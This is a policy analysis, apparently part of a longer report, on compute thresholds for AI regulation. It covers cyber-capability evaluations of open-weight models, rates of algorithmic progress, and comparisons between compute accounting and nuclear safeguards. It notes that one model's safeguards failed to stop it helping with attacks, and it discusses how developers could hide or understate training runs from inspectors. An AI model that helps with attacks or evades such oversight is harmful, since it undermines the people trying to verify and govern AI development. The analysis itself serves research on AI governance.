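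The second kind of test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out. The network had no defenders and raised no alarms, so success there would not guarantee success against a well-protected company.

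V4-Pro therefore looks close to the frontier in one hacking test and well behind it in the other. The institute could not tell whether models got stuck in the long attack because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a plan for that long. It considers the long test weaker evidence because the institute has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A regulator who wanted to know how much compute makes a model dangerous at hacking would get a different answer from each test.

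AISI gives no training compute for any of these models, but a rough estimate for V4-Pro is possible. TokenFeed's *DeepSeek ships 1.6T parameter model for less than a cup of coffee*, an unsigned article on a little-known website, says that the model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on each token and that DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6ND then gives:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

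This estimate is 3% below the European threshold of 10^25, too close to tell which side the model is on. DeepSeek presumably used more compute on later training, so the full total could well exceed the threshold. The source is also weak, and if the article overstated the number of tokens by half, the estimate would be too high by half.

The American threshold is a clearer case. Even if V4-Pro's true total were five times the estimate, it would be less than half of 10^26 operations, and California's law would not apply to the model. If the article's figures are roughly right, a developer can match the hacking skills that a leading closed model showed on short tasks in November 2025 while staying far below the threshold that three American states have adopted.

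The comparison doesn't establish whether that level of skill is dangerous. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, from two newer closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and these jumps prompted international warnings. V4-Pro matched a model from before those jumps. Its results don't show whether open-weight models will catch up with the newer ones, and AISI warns against using them to draw conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

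A later test suggests that catching up may take longer at the highest levels of capability. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They measured how far each model got towards exploiting 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

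Defenders of compute thresholds could cite this as some support, since it fits the view that the most dangerous abilities still appear first in a few leading models. The support would be more direct if the test had also established that those models used much more compute than Kimi K3, but it did not. The American companies' lead might come from better data or from training aimed specifically at programming.

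Evidence about general ability also points to a short delay. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four months since January 2026, slightly wider than in October 2025. The British institute found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months. These findings can both be true because Epoch AI measured general ability and the institute measured one skill.

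A delay in months shows how long defenders have to prepare before an ability becomes freely available, but not how much compute the ability takes, because an open-weight developer might catch up by using more compute or by training more efficiently. To tell which happened, researchers would need reliable compute totals for the models that official bodies test. The institute currently publishes test results without compute totals, and for many closed models the public has only estimates, some of which researchers derived from test results.

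## How fast the right compute threshold moves and who can change it

A compute threshold that lawmakers set correctly today will probably be too high within a few years, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better training data. Estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given capability falls range from a factor of about 3 a year to a factor of about 60.

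### Measuring algorithmic progress

A rate of 3 times a year means that a developer can match this year's result next year with a third of the compute. To estimate the rate, researchers need the training compute, capability, and release date of many models. Developers often keep the compute figures secret. Capability is hard to compare over long periods because the best models soon get nearly full marks on any given benchmark (a standard test).

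Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and describes two methods for making them. Some researchers choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draw a trend line through those models' compute over time. Others write an equation that links capability, compute and release date, and fit it to all the models at once.

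The figure of 3 times a year comes from an equation in a study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) of how well language models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text. The study counted only the compute used in pre-training. According to Epoch AI, a recalculation with newer data puts the 95% confidence interval at 1.5 to 64 times a year. The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. One critic, Parker Whitfill, argues that this assumption could make progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

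Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the short life of benchmarks by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 test scores. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models had scores on several of the same benchmarks, the researchers could compare an old model with a new one even if the two had no benchmark in common.

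They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k × log(F) + b

Here *k* measures how much capability increases with compute, and *b* measures the quality of the developer's methods and data. When *b* rises, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. The saving depends on the rise in *b* divided by *k*, so a small error in *k* can change the estimate a lot. The central estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of 6 each year. If the true *k* were half as large, that factor would be 36, even if *b* rose no faster. Epoch AI gives a range of 2 to 50, depending on which family of models the researchers use to estimate *k*.

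The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher, first author of the institute's draft treaty. He objects that the main result in the *Rosetta Stone* paper relies on an estimate of *k* from only 12 models, all in Meta's Llama series. He instead used models released from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI's estimates of their compute, and their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, he found the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to measure how fast the required compute fell.

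Scher's lines range from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of nearly 60. The steepest line covers only seven months of 2025 and starts with Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute. According to the estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less about a week later, although Scher accepts that nobody improved training methods tenfold in a week. Without that line, the weighted average would fall to about 25 and the median would hardly change, so the figure of 16 is much better supported than the 60 in the title. Scher expects about 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

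In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted an equation to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the progress all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, by a factor of 7.5 between the first part of that period and the last. That is a factor of about 3.4 per year, measured between the midpoints of the two parts.

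Their results also show that a single yearly rate leaves out large differences in efficiency between and within developers. The most efficient developer matched the performance of small developers with about a sixtieth of the compute. Within one company, some models were 41 times as efficient as others, even after allowing for release dates. The compute needed for a dangerous ability may therefore depend as much on who is training the model as on the year.

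| Estimate | Models covered | Yearly fall in required compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 179 models, mostly pre-training | 6 times | 2–50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | 2023–2025, some effects of post-training | 16 to 60 times | 2–200 (overall view) |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | 809 models, shared progress only | About 3.4 times (converted) | Not given as a yearly rate |
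| Epoch AI | Judgement from published estimates, all training | 10 times | 2–50 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts efficiency progress at 2 to 6 times a year, citing research from 2024. A later estimate, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is lower than most, at about 2.5 times a year. It pools four estimates and gives most weight to the fall in compute needed to run a finished model, which a training threshold doesn't count. Tadepalli notes that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

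### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Some researchers study the frontier and ask how much the most capable models gain from better methods. Others study catching up, or how quickly developers learn to match an existing model with less compute. Catching up is easier, partly because developers already know the result is possible. They can also use distillation, training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one.

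Mertens and colleagues found a large difference between frontier models and those behind them. They attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, and a modest share to better methods. But the least compute needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. If both falls took the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, the annual rates are about 6-fold and 60-fold. The same dataset can support an estimate near the *Rosetta Stone* figure or one near MIRI's headline figure, depending on whose models the researcher includes.

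Both kinds of progress matter to a regulator. If frontier gains still come mostly from compute, the first model with a new dangerous ability will probably be very large, so a compute threshold will cover it. The threshold becomes less useful later, when other developers reproduce the ability with smaller training runs. The rate at which they catch up is then the better guide.

The estimates also treat distillation differently. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, because the compute for a distilled model's final training run leaves out the work that went into the stronger model it learned from. Scher includes them because developers will keep using existing models to train new ones. His choice suits a regulator who wants to know how soon an ability will spread, as long as the stronger model is available to copy from. If developers restrict access to their best models,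 catching up might be slower.

Scher's method probably gives rates that are too high. It selects the lowest compute figure at each level, so any model whose compute has been underestimated can set the record. An early version of his analysis gave rates of about 200 times a year until he corrected errors in the records of a few models. Newer models may also have been trained for the tests in the index, and some need less training compute because they use more when they answer.

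The older figure of 3 times a year is probably too low for catching up, because it covers only pre-training up to 2023. A commenter who criticised Scher's method agreed with him on this. Their forecasts were also closer than their argument suggests. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall twentyfold in the year after its release, and the commenter predicted about thirteenfold. A rate between 6 and 20 times a year therefore seems a reasonable working assumption, although none of the evidence rules out 3.

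The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared small models trained with old and new methods. The transformer, a newer design, needed about a sixth as much compute as an older one at 10^15 operations and about a twenty-sixth as much at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued up to 10^23 operations, the new methods together would cut the compute needed by a factor of more than 20,000. Most of that reduction would come from switching to transformers and better balancing model size against training data.

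On this account, developers gained much of their measured efficiency by using a few good ideas at ever larger scale. These gains would be smaller in smaller training runs. The compute needed for an ability might then fall quickly from 10^26 operations to 10^25 but take much longer to fall to 10^20. However, the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, so the researchers had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to reach 10^23. The experiments also did not test improvements in data, which Epoch AI suspects account for most of the progress.

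Epoch AI offers a simple check on the high estimates. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient. The two designs aren't different enough to explain a gain that large. Better data, distillation and larger scale might together explain the rest, but Epoch AI is not sure they are enough.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

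Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, and that the compute needed for it then falls by a factor of *r* each year. The time until a developer can reach the same ability with a smaller amount is:

years = log(starting compute ÷ smaller amount) / log(r)

For a tenfold fall, this is 1 / log₁₀(r). The next table applies the formula to several of the published rates. The last column uses the price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, about $7 million for 10^25 operations, and does not adjust for any later fall in the price of computing.

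| Yearly rate | Time until 10^25 operations are enough | Compute needed after two years | Cost of the final training run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | $7.8 million |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.9 million |
| 10 times | 1 year | 10^24 | $700,000 |
| 16 times | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 | $270,000 |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | $19,000 |

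If the compute needed to train a model with the ability fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would still be just above the European threshold after two years, and too expensive for most criminals. If it fell by a factor of 60 each year, an individual could afford it by then.

A threshold set somewhat below the compute used to train the first dangerous model will cover later models with the same ability for a little while. If the ability first takes 5 × 10^26 operations and the threshold is 10^26, a developer could reach it below the threshold after about 18 months if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, 11 months if it falls by a factor of 6, and less than five months if it falls by a factor of 60. American state lawmakers who wanted their 10^26 threshold to keep covering the ability would have to lower it within that time.

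Nuclear inspectors have never faced such rapid change. If the amount of plutonium needed for a weapon fell by a factor of three each year, the IAEA's 8 kg threshold would shrink to about 33 grams after five years. With a factor of six, it would shrink to about one gram.

The requirement probably falls less steadily than the table suggests. The first developer to reach an ability often uses more compute than necessary, as Grok 3's developer probably did, and others can remove that waste only once. The fastest rates are also based on only a few years of scores on general benchmarks. Researchers have not measured how fast compute requirements fall for designing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Those requirements may fall more slowly, especially if developers mainly improve the skills that popular benchmarks test.

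Progress could also speed up. AI systems already do some of the work of AI researchers, and better systems might find better training methods faster. Tadepalli modelled whether this could become a self-sustaining acceleration without more computing hardware or human researchers. The acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations, though he says this figure is not a forecast of how likely it is. The speed of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than any other factor. A regulator who planned reviews around past rates of progress could therefore fall behind just when the threshold mattered most.

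*The Closing Window* (2026) considers what happens if the compute needed to train dangerous models keeps falling. At first, governments can lower the threshold for the chip clusters they already monitor. Later, developers could train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, and lowering the legal threshold would not help. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, regulating compute would probably become infeasible. Because of this risk, MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research on training methods.

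### Reasons to raise the number and reasons to lower it

Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, but developers' growing budgets are a reason to raise it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold each year, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. A threshold that only the most advanced models exceed when lawmakers set it soon covers many ordinary models too.

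Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed compute thresholds. They fitted their method to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They first projected the world's total AI compute, which grows about 4.1 times a year in their central case. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one accounted for about 90% of training compute.

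| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of new models above each threshold also grows every year, so a regulator's workload would rise faster and faster. The forecast probably misses some models, especially smaller ones, because Epoch AI's database lists only models that are notable in some way. The forecast also leaves out versions that other companies modify. But some of the models it counts would fall outside European law, for example if their developers offered them only in China. The forecast is therefore a better guide to growth than to the number of models officials will have to examine.

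Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They think the lower threshold covers too many models from earlier generations, which probably pose no systemic risk. They also expect society to adapt to AI. For example, a model that can find flaws in software is less dangerous once defenders have used similar models to fix those flaws. But they acknowledge that, because of algorithmic progress, a regulator who wanted to keep covering the same capabilities would have to lower the threshold.

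These two aims soon lead to very different thresholds. Suppose both start at 10^26 operations. A threshold that rises by a factor of 5 each year to track the largest training runs would reach 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. One that falls by a factor of 6 each year to track a fixed ability would reach 2.8 × 10^24, which is 900 times lower. A compromise halfway between them on a logarithmic scale would still be near 10^26, and would cover many harmless models while missing most of the small models that had acquired the ability.

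Lawmakers therefore have to decide what the threshold is for, which Erben and colleagues leave open. It should rise with the largest training runs if it is meant to show regulators what new abilities are coming, but fall if it is meant to keep safeguards on every model with a known dangerous ability. Lawmakers could also set two thresholds, requiring a full examination above the higher one and a short notification above the lower one. The lower threshold would still go out of date quickly, but a mistake in setting it would burden developers less.

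Mertens and colleagues think progress at the frontier may slow and depend more on better methods if budgets stop growing so fast. The number of models above a fixed threshold would then rise more slowly, which would weaken the case for raising it. The case for lowering the threshold would remain, because the compute needed for existing abilities could keep falling.

### Who can change the number

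Changes in technology have given the IAEA little reason to revise its values. Its values for uranium date from 1980, and even critics who want lower values don't claim that a weapon needs less material every year.

Revision would also be expensive. Moore estimates that halving the value for plutonium would roughly double the frequency of inspections, but still thinks the values need to be evaluated continually and changed if the risk of keeping them becomes too great.

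Lowering a compute threshold would also create extra work, though perhaps less than expected. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028, cutting the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would roughly double the number of models to examine. The increase would probably be larger, because the database omits more of the smaller models. In April 2025 the same cut would have multiplied the number of models by about 15.

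The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets it do this through a delegated act, a rule that the Commission makes under powers granted by the law and that the European Parliament or the member states can block. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the Act contains no formula for adjusting the number automatically. In October 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

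Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year. Reviewers would look at how many models exceed it, how capable recent models are, and how much more efficient training has become. If the compute needed for an existing ability falls by a factor of 3 a year, it would fall by a factor of 1.7 between reviews. Annual factors of 6 and 60 would give 2.4 and 7.7. Half-yearly reviews could therefore keep a threshold roughly up to date at the two slower rates. At the fastest rate, the threshold would be off by a factor of almost eight by the next review, and the time needed to pass a delegated act would add to the delay.

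Reviewers would also need better evidence. The most direct way to measure an improvement is an ablation study, in which researchers train a model with and without the improvement and compare the results. At the scale of the largest models, this is too expensive for most academics. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators could pay for targeted ablation studies. Without such studies, officials would have to choose between estimates that differ as widely as MIRI's and those of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues.

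California's Department of Technology can recommend a new threshold in yearly reviews that begin in 2027, but legislators would have to adopt it. New York and Illinois wrote the same number into their own laws, so if California changed its threshold, it would differ from theirs until they made the same change. South Korea's threshold should be easier to change because the science ministry set it by decree.

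A formula could avoid these delays. Erben and colleagues suggest, for example, setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used for the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that about 14 to 16 new models a year would exceed such a threshold between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. Regulators could use this estimate to plan their staffing.

But under this formula, the threshold would change only when the largest training run did. Suppose the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, putting the threshold at 5 × 10^25. If another company then trained a model with 10^27, the threshold would double, and a model trained with 7 × 10^25 would drop out of the rules although it had not changed. In this way, one company's spending could reduce its competitors' duties. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer might prefer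 to keep secret. Erben and colleagues suggest using the general trend in training compute to make the formula less sensitive to a single model.

The United States briefly adopted a compute threshold for closed models that was meant to rise as the best open-weight models improved. It was part of the AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to restrict exports of advanced chips and of the weights of some AI models. The controls on weights began at 10^26 operations, as Kumar and Manning describe, and did not apply to open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, shortly before most of its requirements were due to apply.

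The moving threshold made sense for export controls, because a government gains little by restricting the export of one model if anyone can download an equally capable one. It would make less sense for safety rules. If a developer published a dangerous open-weight model, the threshold would rise and the rules would no longer cover closed models of similar ability. Yet a company that serves one of those closed models to millions of people could still prevent harm by testing it and refusing dangerous requests.

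## Whether compute can be accounted for like nuclear material

Enforcing a compute threshold requires finding out which models exceed it. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical means of checking those figures or of discovering unreported training runs. Nuclear inspectors also start with what operators report, but they compare it with their own measurements.

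### How nuclear accountancy works

The IAEA Bulletin gives the aim of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material. The basic method resembles a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg, and measures 570 kg on site at the end. According to the books it should have 600 kg, so 30 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, it may be stuck in pipes or mixed with waste, or one of the measurements may be slightly wrong. The difference can also be negative, when a plant seems to hold more than it should.

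Measurement error matters most where a plant handles plutonium as a solution or a powder. For reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, Cochran puts the typical difference between recorded and measured plutonium at 0.5 to 1% of throughput. Used fuel is about 1% plutonium, so a plant that processes 800 tonnes a year handles about 8,000 kg of plutonium. A 1% error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, and a theft of that size would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary error.

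Inspectors therefore have to work with two probabilities. The detection probability is the chance that they will notice if a given amount has gone missing. The false alarm probability is the chance that they will raise an alarm when nothing has. Investigating smaller differences increases both.

Suppose the plant's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, and inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each year. They should then investigate whenever the balance shows more than about 132 kg missing. The table shows how often they would investigate.

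| Plutonium actually removed in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

The loss of one significant quantity would barely change the chance of an alarm. To have a 95% chance of detecting it, inspectors would need a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plutonium the plant handles.

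More frequent balances help to some extent. The plant handles about 667 kg a month, and 1% of that is less than one significant quantity. If each month's errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the year falls to about 23 kg. But if an instrument reads 1% too high all year, every monthly balance contains the same error.

Nuclear plants have reported large discrepancies in their plutonium accounts. In 2003 a Japanese official said that the Tokai reprocessing plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than estimates had predicted, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. He attributed most of the gap to measurement problems and miscalculation. In 2005 Britain's Sellafield plant could not account for about 30 kg, an amount the UK Atomic Energy Authority called "within international standards", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Plant Can't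 Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*. Neither case is evidence of theft, but the Japanese gap was about 25 significant quantities, and accounts with errors that large could not rule theft out.

Inspectors supplement the accounts by checking a plant's layout and keeping the plant under surveillance, as Baker (2023) describes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Some critics think that even this is not enough for the largest plants. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues for forbidding such plants unless there are highly credible assurances against diversion.

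The IAEA also has timeliness goals, which set the longest it wants a diversion to go undetected. In 2005, Cochran quoted goals of one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for material such as low-enriched uranium. The agency could allow more time in a state where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

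Cochran found the one-month goal puzzling because it was much longer than the IAEA's estimate of the time needed to turn plutonium metal into weapon components, yet too short for diplomatic pressure to work. He added that inspections were less frequent than the goals required, because the agency lacked resources and member states resisted.

### Two ways to count training compute

An inspector can work out a training run's total from the model or from the hardware. The model-based count puts the numbers of parameters and training tokens into the formula C ≈ 6ND. The hardware-based count multiplies four numbers:

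training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into the training calculation. It is always below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and achieves 40% of it:

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (5.2 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

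If the developer reports a model with 200 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, the model-based count gives 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The two totals agree, which makes both more credible. To understate the total without arousing suspicion, the developer would have to falsify both sets of records consistently.

The model-based count is fairly accurate if its inputs are correct. An inspector with access to the finished model can count its parameters, but the model contains no record of how many tokens the developer trained it on. If the developer reported 6 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion, the count would be about a third of the true total.

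Utilisation is the weak point in the hardware-based count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software, and that about 50% is common in training. Weather also has an effect, as when the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day.

An inspector who knew only the number of chips and hours could therefore be wrong by a factor of 90, much larger than the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. Knowing what kind of job the chips were doing narrows the range greatly. If utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the 60-day run used between 1.6 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^25 operations. Both figures are above the European threshold and far below the American one.

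The two counts can also differ when both are correct. To save memory, developers sometimes discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Baker and colleagues distinguish between model operations, which include each calculation once, and hardware operations, which include the repeats. If a training program recalculated all of these results, it would perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. A total of 8 × 10^25 model operations would then be about 1.07 × 10^26 hardware operations, putting the model below the American threshold on the first count and above it on the second. Lawmakers can remove this ambiguity by specifying which operations to count.

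Other errors matter only for models close to a threshold. If estimates can be too high or too low by a factor of 1.25, inspectors applying a threshold of 10^26 would be unsure about models between 8 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, this would affect about a fifth of those in a tenfold range centred on the threshold. Where the threshold is only a first filter, a regulator could examine all the uncertain cases.

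An error of 25% in a training total leaves it unclear whether a few models exceed the threshold, while an error of 1% at a large reprocessing plant can hide the loss of ten significant quantities of plutonium. Compute looks easier to measure by this standard, but the tasks differ because the regulator only has to decide whether one total is above or below a threshold, whereas nuclear inspectors are looking for a small difference between two large quantities.

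### Looking for undeclared training

Compute accounting becomes much harder when inspectors want to show that a data centre did nothing beyond what its owner declared, as they would under a treaty that capped training runs. They would then need a balance like the one for plutonium:

compute unaccounted for = all the computation performed − computation in declared jobs

The declared jobs would have to include work that does not count as training, such as answering users' questions. A data centre with 100,000 chips, running at the same speed and utilisation as before, performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. If inspectors can measure this only to within 10%, they could miss 1.3 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a model above the American threshold. With an error of 1%, they could still miss enough to train a model above the European one. To be sure of detecting a run of 10^24 operations,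 the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would begin its ban, they would need an error below 0.1%.

A developer could also spread an undeclared training run over many months by saving the partly trained model and continuing later. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty when a state removes material a little at a time.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to draw up the balance with sensors outside the chips. The simplest is to count the hours for which chips were active and compare them with the hours that the declared jobs should have taken. Suppose 10,000 chips ran for 1,000 hours, making 10 million chip-hours, and the developer declares a training run of 1.44 × 10^25 operations. An inspector who assumes 50% utilisation would expect the run to take:

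1.44 × 10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 3,600 × 0.5) = 8 million chip-hours

That leaves 2 million chip-hours unexplained. The developer may have used them for an undeclared run of 3.6 × 10^24 operations, or it may have been honest but achieved only 40% utilisation, in which case the declared run would have taken all 10 million.

The inspector deliberately assumes high utilisation, because otherwise an unusually efficient developer would have spare chip hours that the accounts did not show. This assumption causes false alarms when developers are less efficient. Baker and colleagues suggest giving these developers technical help to use their chips better, but countries might not want to share such expertise with each other.

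Inspectors could also measure the chips' electricity use and multiply it by the operations they perform per unit of energy. That ratio varies with the number format, how much data the chips move, their clock speed and their temperature. Another method is to compare the pattern of power use or data traffic over time with the pattern inspectors would expect from the declared job. Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems with all three methods.

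The published evidence on recognising training from such patterns is limited. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only in data centres whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to defeat them, and no published study gives a false positive rate for detecting training from power use.

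Even a classifier that is 95% accurate would raise many false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, ten of which are undeclared training runs, and the classifier correctly identifies 95% of each kind of job. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 harmless jobs, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false.

Inspectors also have to check that the declared jobs took place. They could ask the developer to save copies of the model during training, then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches to see whether one copy leads to the next. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole job, much as nuclear inspectors can analyse a sample instead of everything in the store. To protect the developer's secrets, Baker and colleagues propose doing the reruns on a small cluster that both sides have secured, and letting only a short result,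 such as a pass or a fail, leave it.

### Counting the chips

Counting chips is much easier than reconstructing what they computed. Each chip is a separate object, so an inspector with a list of serial numbers can check whether it is where it should be. Nuclear inspectors can likewise count the fuel at most power reactors, because the uranium comes in sealed assemblies. Measurement becomes difficult only when a reprocessing plant cuts the assemblies open and dissolves the fuel.

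No international body counts AI chips, so the best census comes from public information. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It also found facilities that house about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips without an identified owner, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

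An inspectorate could probably do much better than Epoch AI, which looked only for large, visible data centres, using permits, company documents and satellite images, and could not require anyone to answer questions. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of many more chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

They treat the million missing chips as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit is not very useful, because a million H100s in one place, at 40% utilisation, would perform 10^26 operations in about three days. The missing chips probably belong to many different owners, but the census cannot confirm this.

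Once chips leave the factory, they are harder to track than nuclear material, which is relatively rare and emits radiation. An inspectorate would have a better chance of registering them during production, which depends on a few companies. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that frontier AI chips need. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging for these chips, and no other company can do it at a similar scale.

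Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking from the factory to work with today's supply chain, whatever the compute threshold. If it failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. They considered only technical feasibility, and halting production would certainly also face legal, commercial and political obstacles.

Tracking new chips would not account for those already sold. These untracked chips would eventually matter less, since AI chips wear out or become outdated within years, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. But they might at first become more dangerous, because developers can train better models on the same chips as their methods improve.

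### Finding hidden data centres

Nuclear inspectors have had more trouble with undeclared sites than with declared ones. According to Baker's 2023 study, the early safeguards system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system, and the study found no known major failures of the strongest version.

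Koopmanschap and Barten judge satellite surveillance reliable for data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is roughly what 10,000 H100-equivalents draw (one H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips with the computing power of one Nvidia H100). The clearest sign is the cooling equipment, because a data centre of this size fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

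The next table assumes each chip has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and runs at 40% utilisation, so 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 29 days | Large industrial site |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 290 days | Unusual cooling for its size |
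| 1,000 | 1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | 79 years | No distinctive sign |

Satellites are better suited to enforcing the American threshold than the European one. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 operations within a year would take about 7,900 chips, and a site holding that many is close to the size that satellites can find. The European threshold of 10^25 would take about 790 chips, and a site that small could easily go unnoticed. Better training methods and more efficient chips will both shrink the sites that inspectors must find. With more efficient chips, a 10 MW data centre can hold more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

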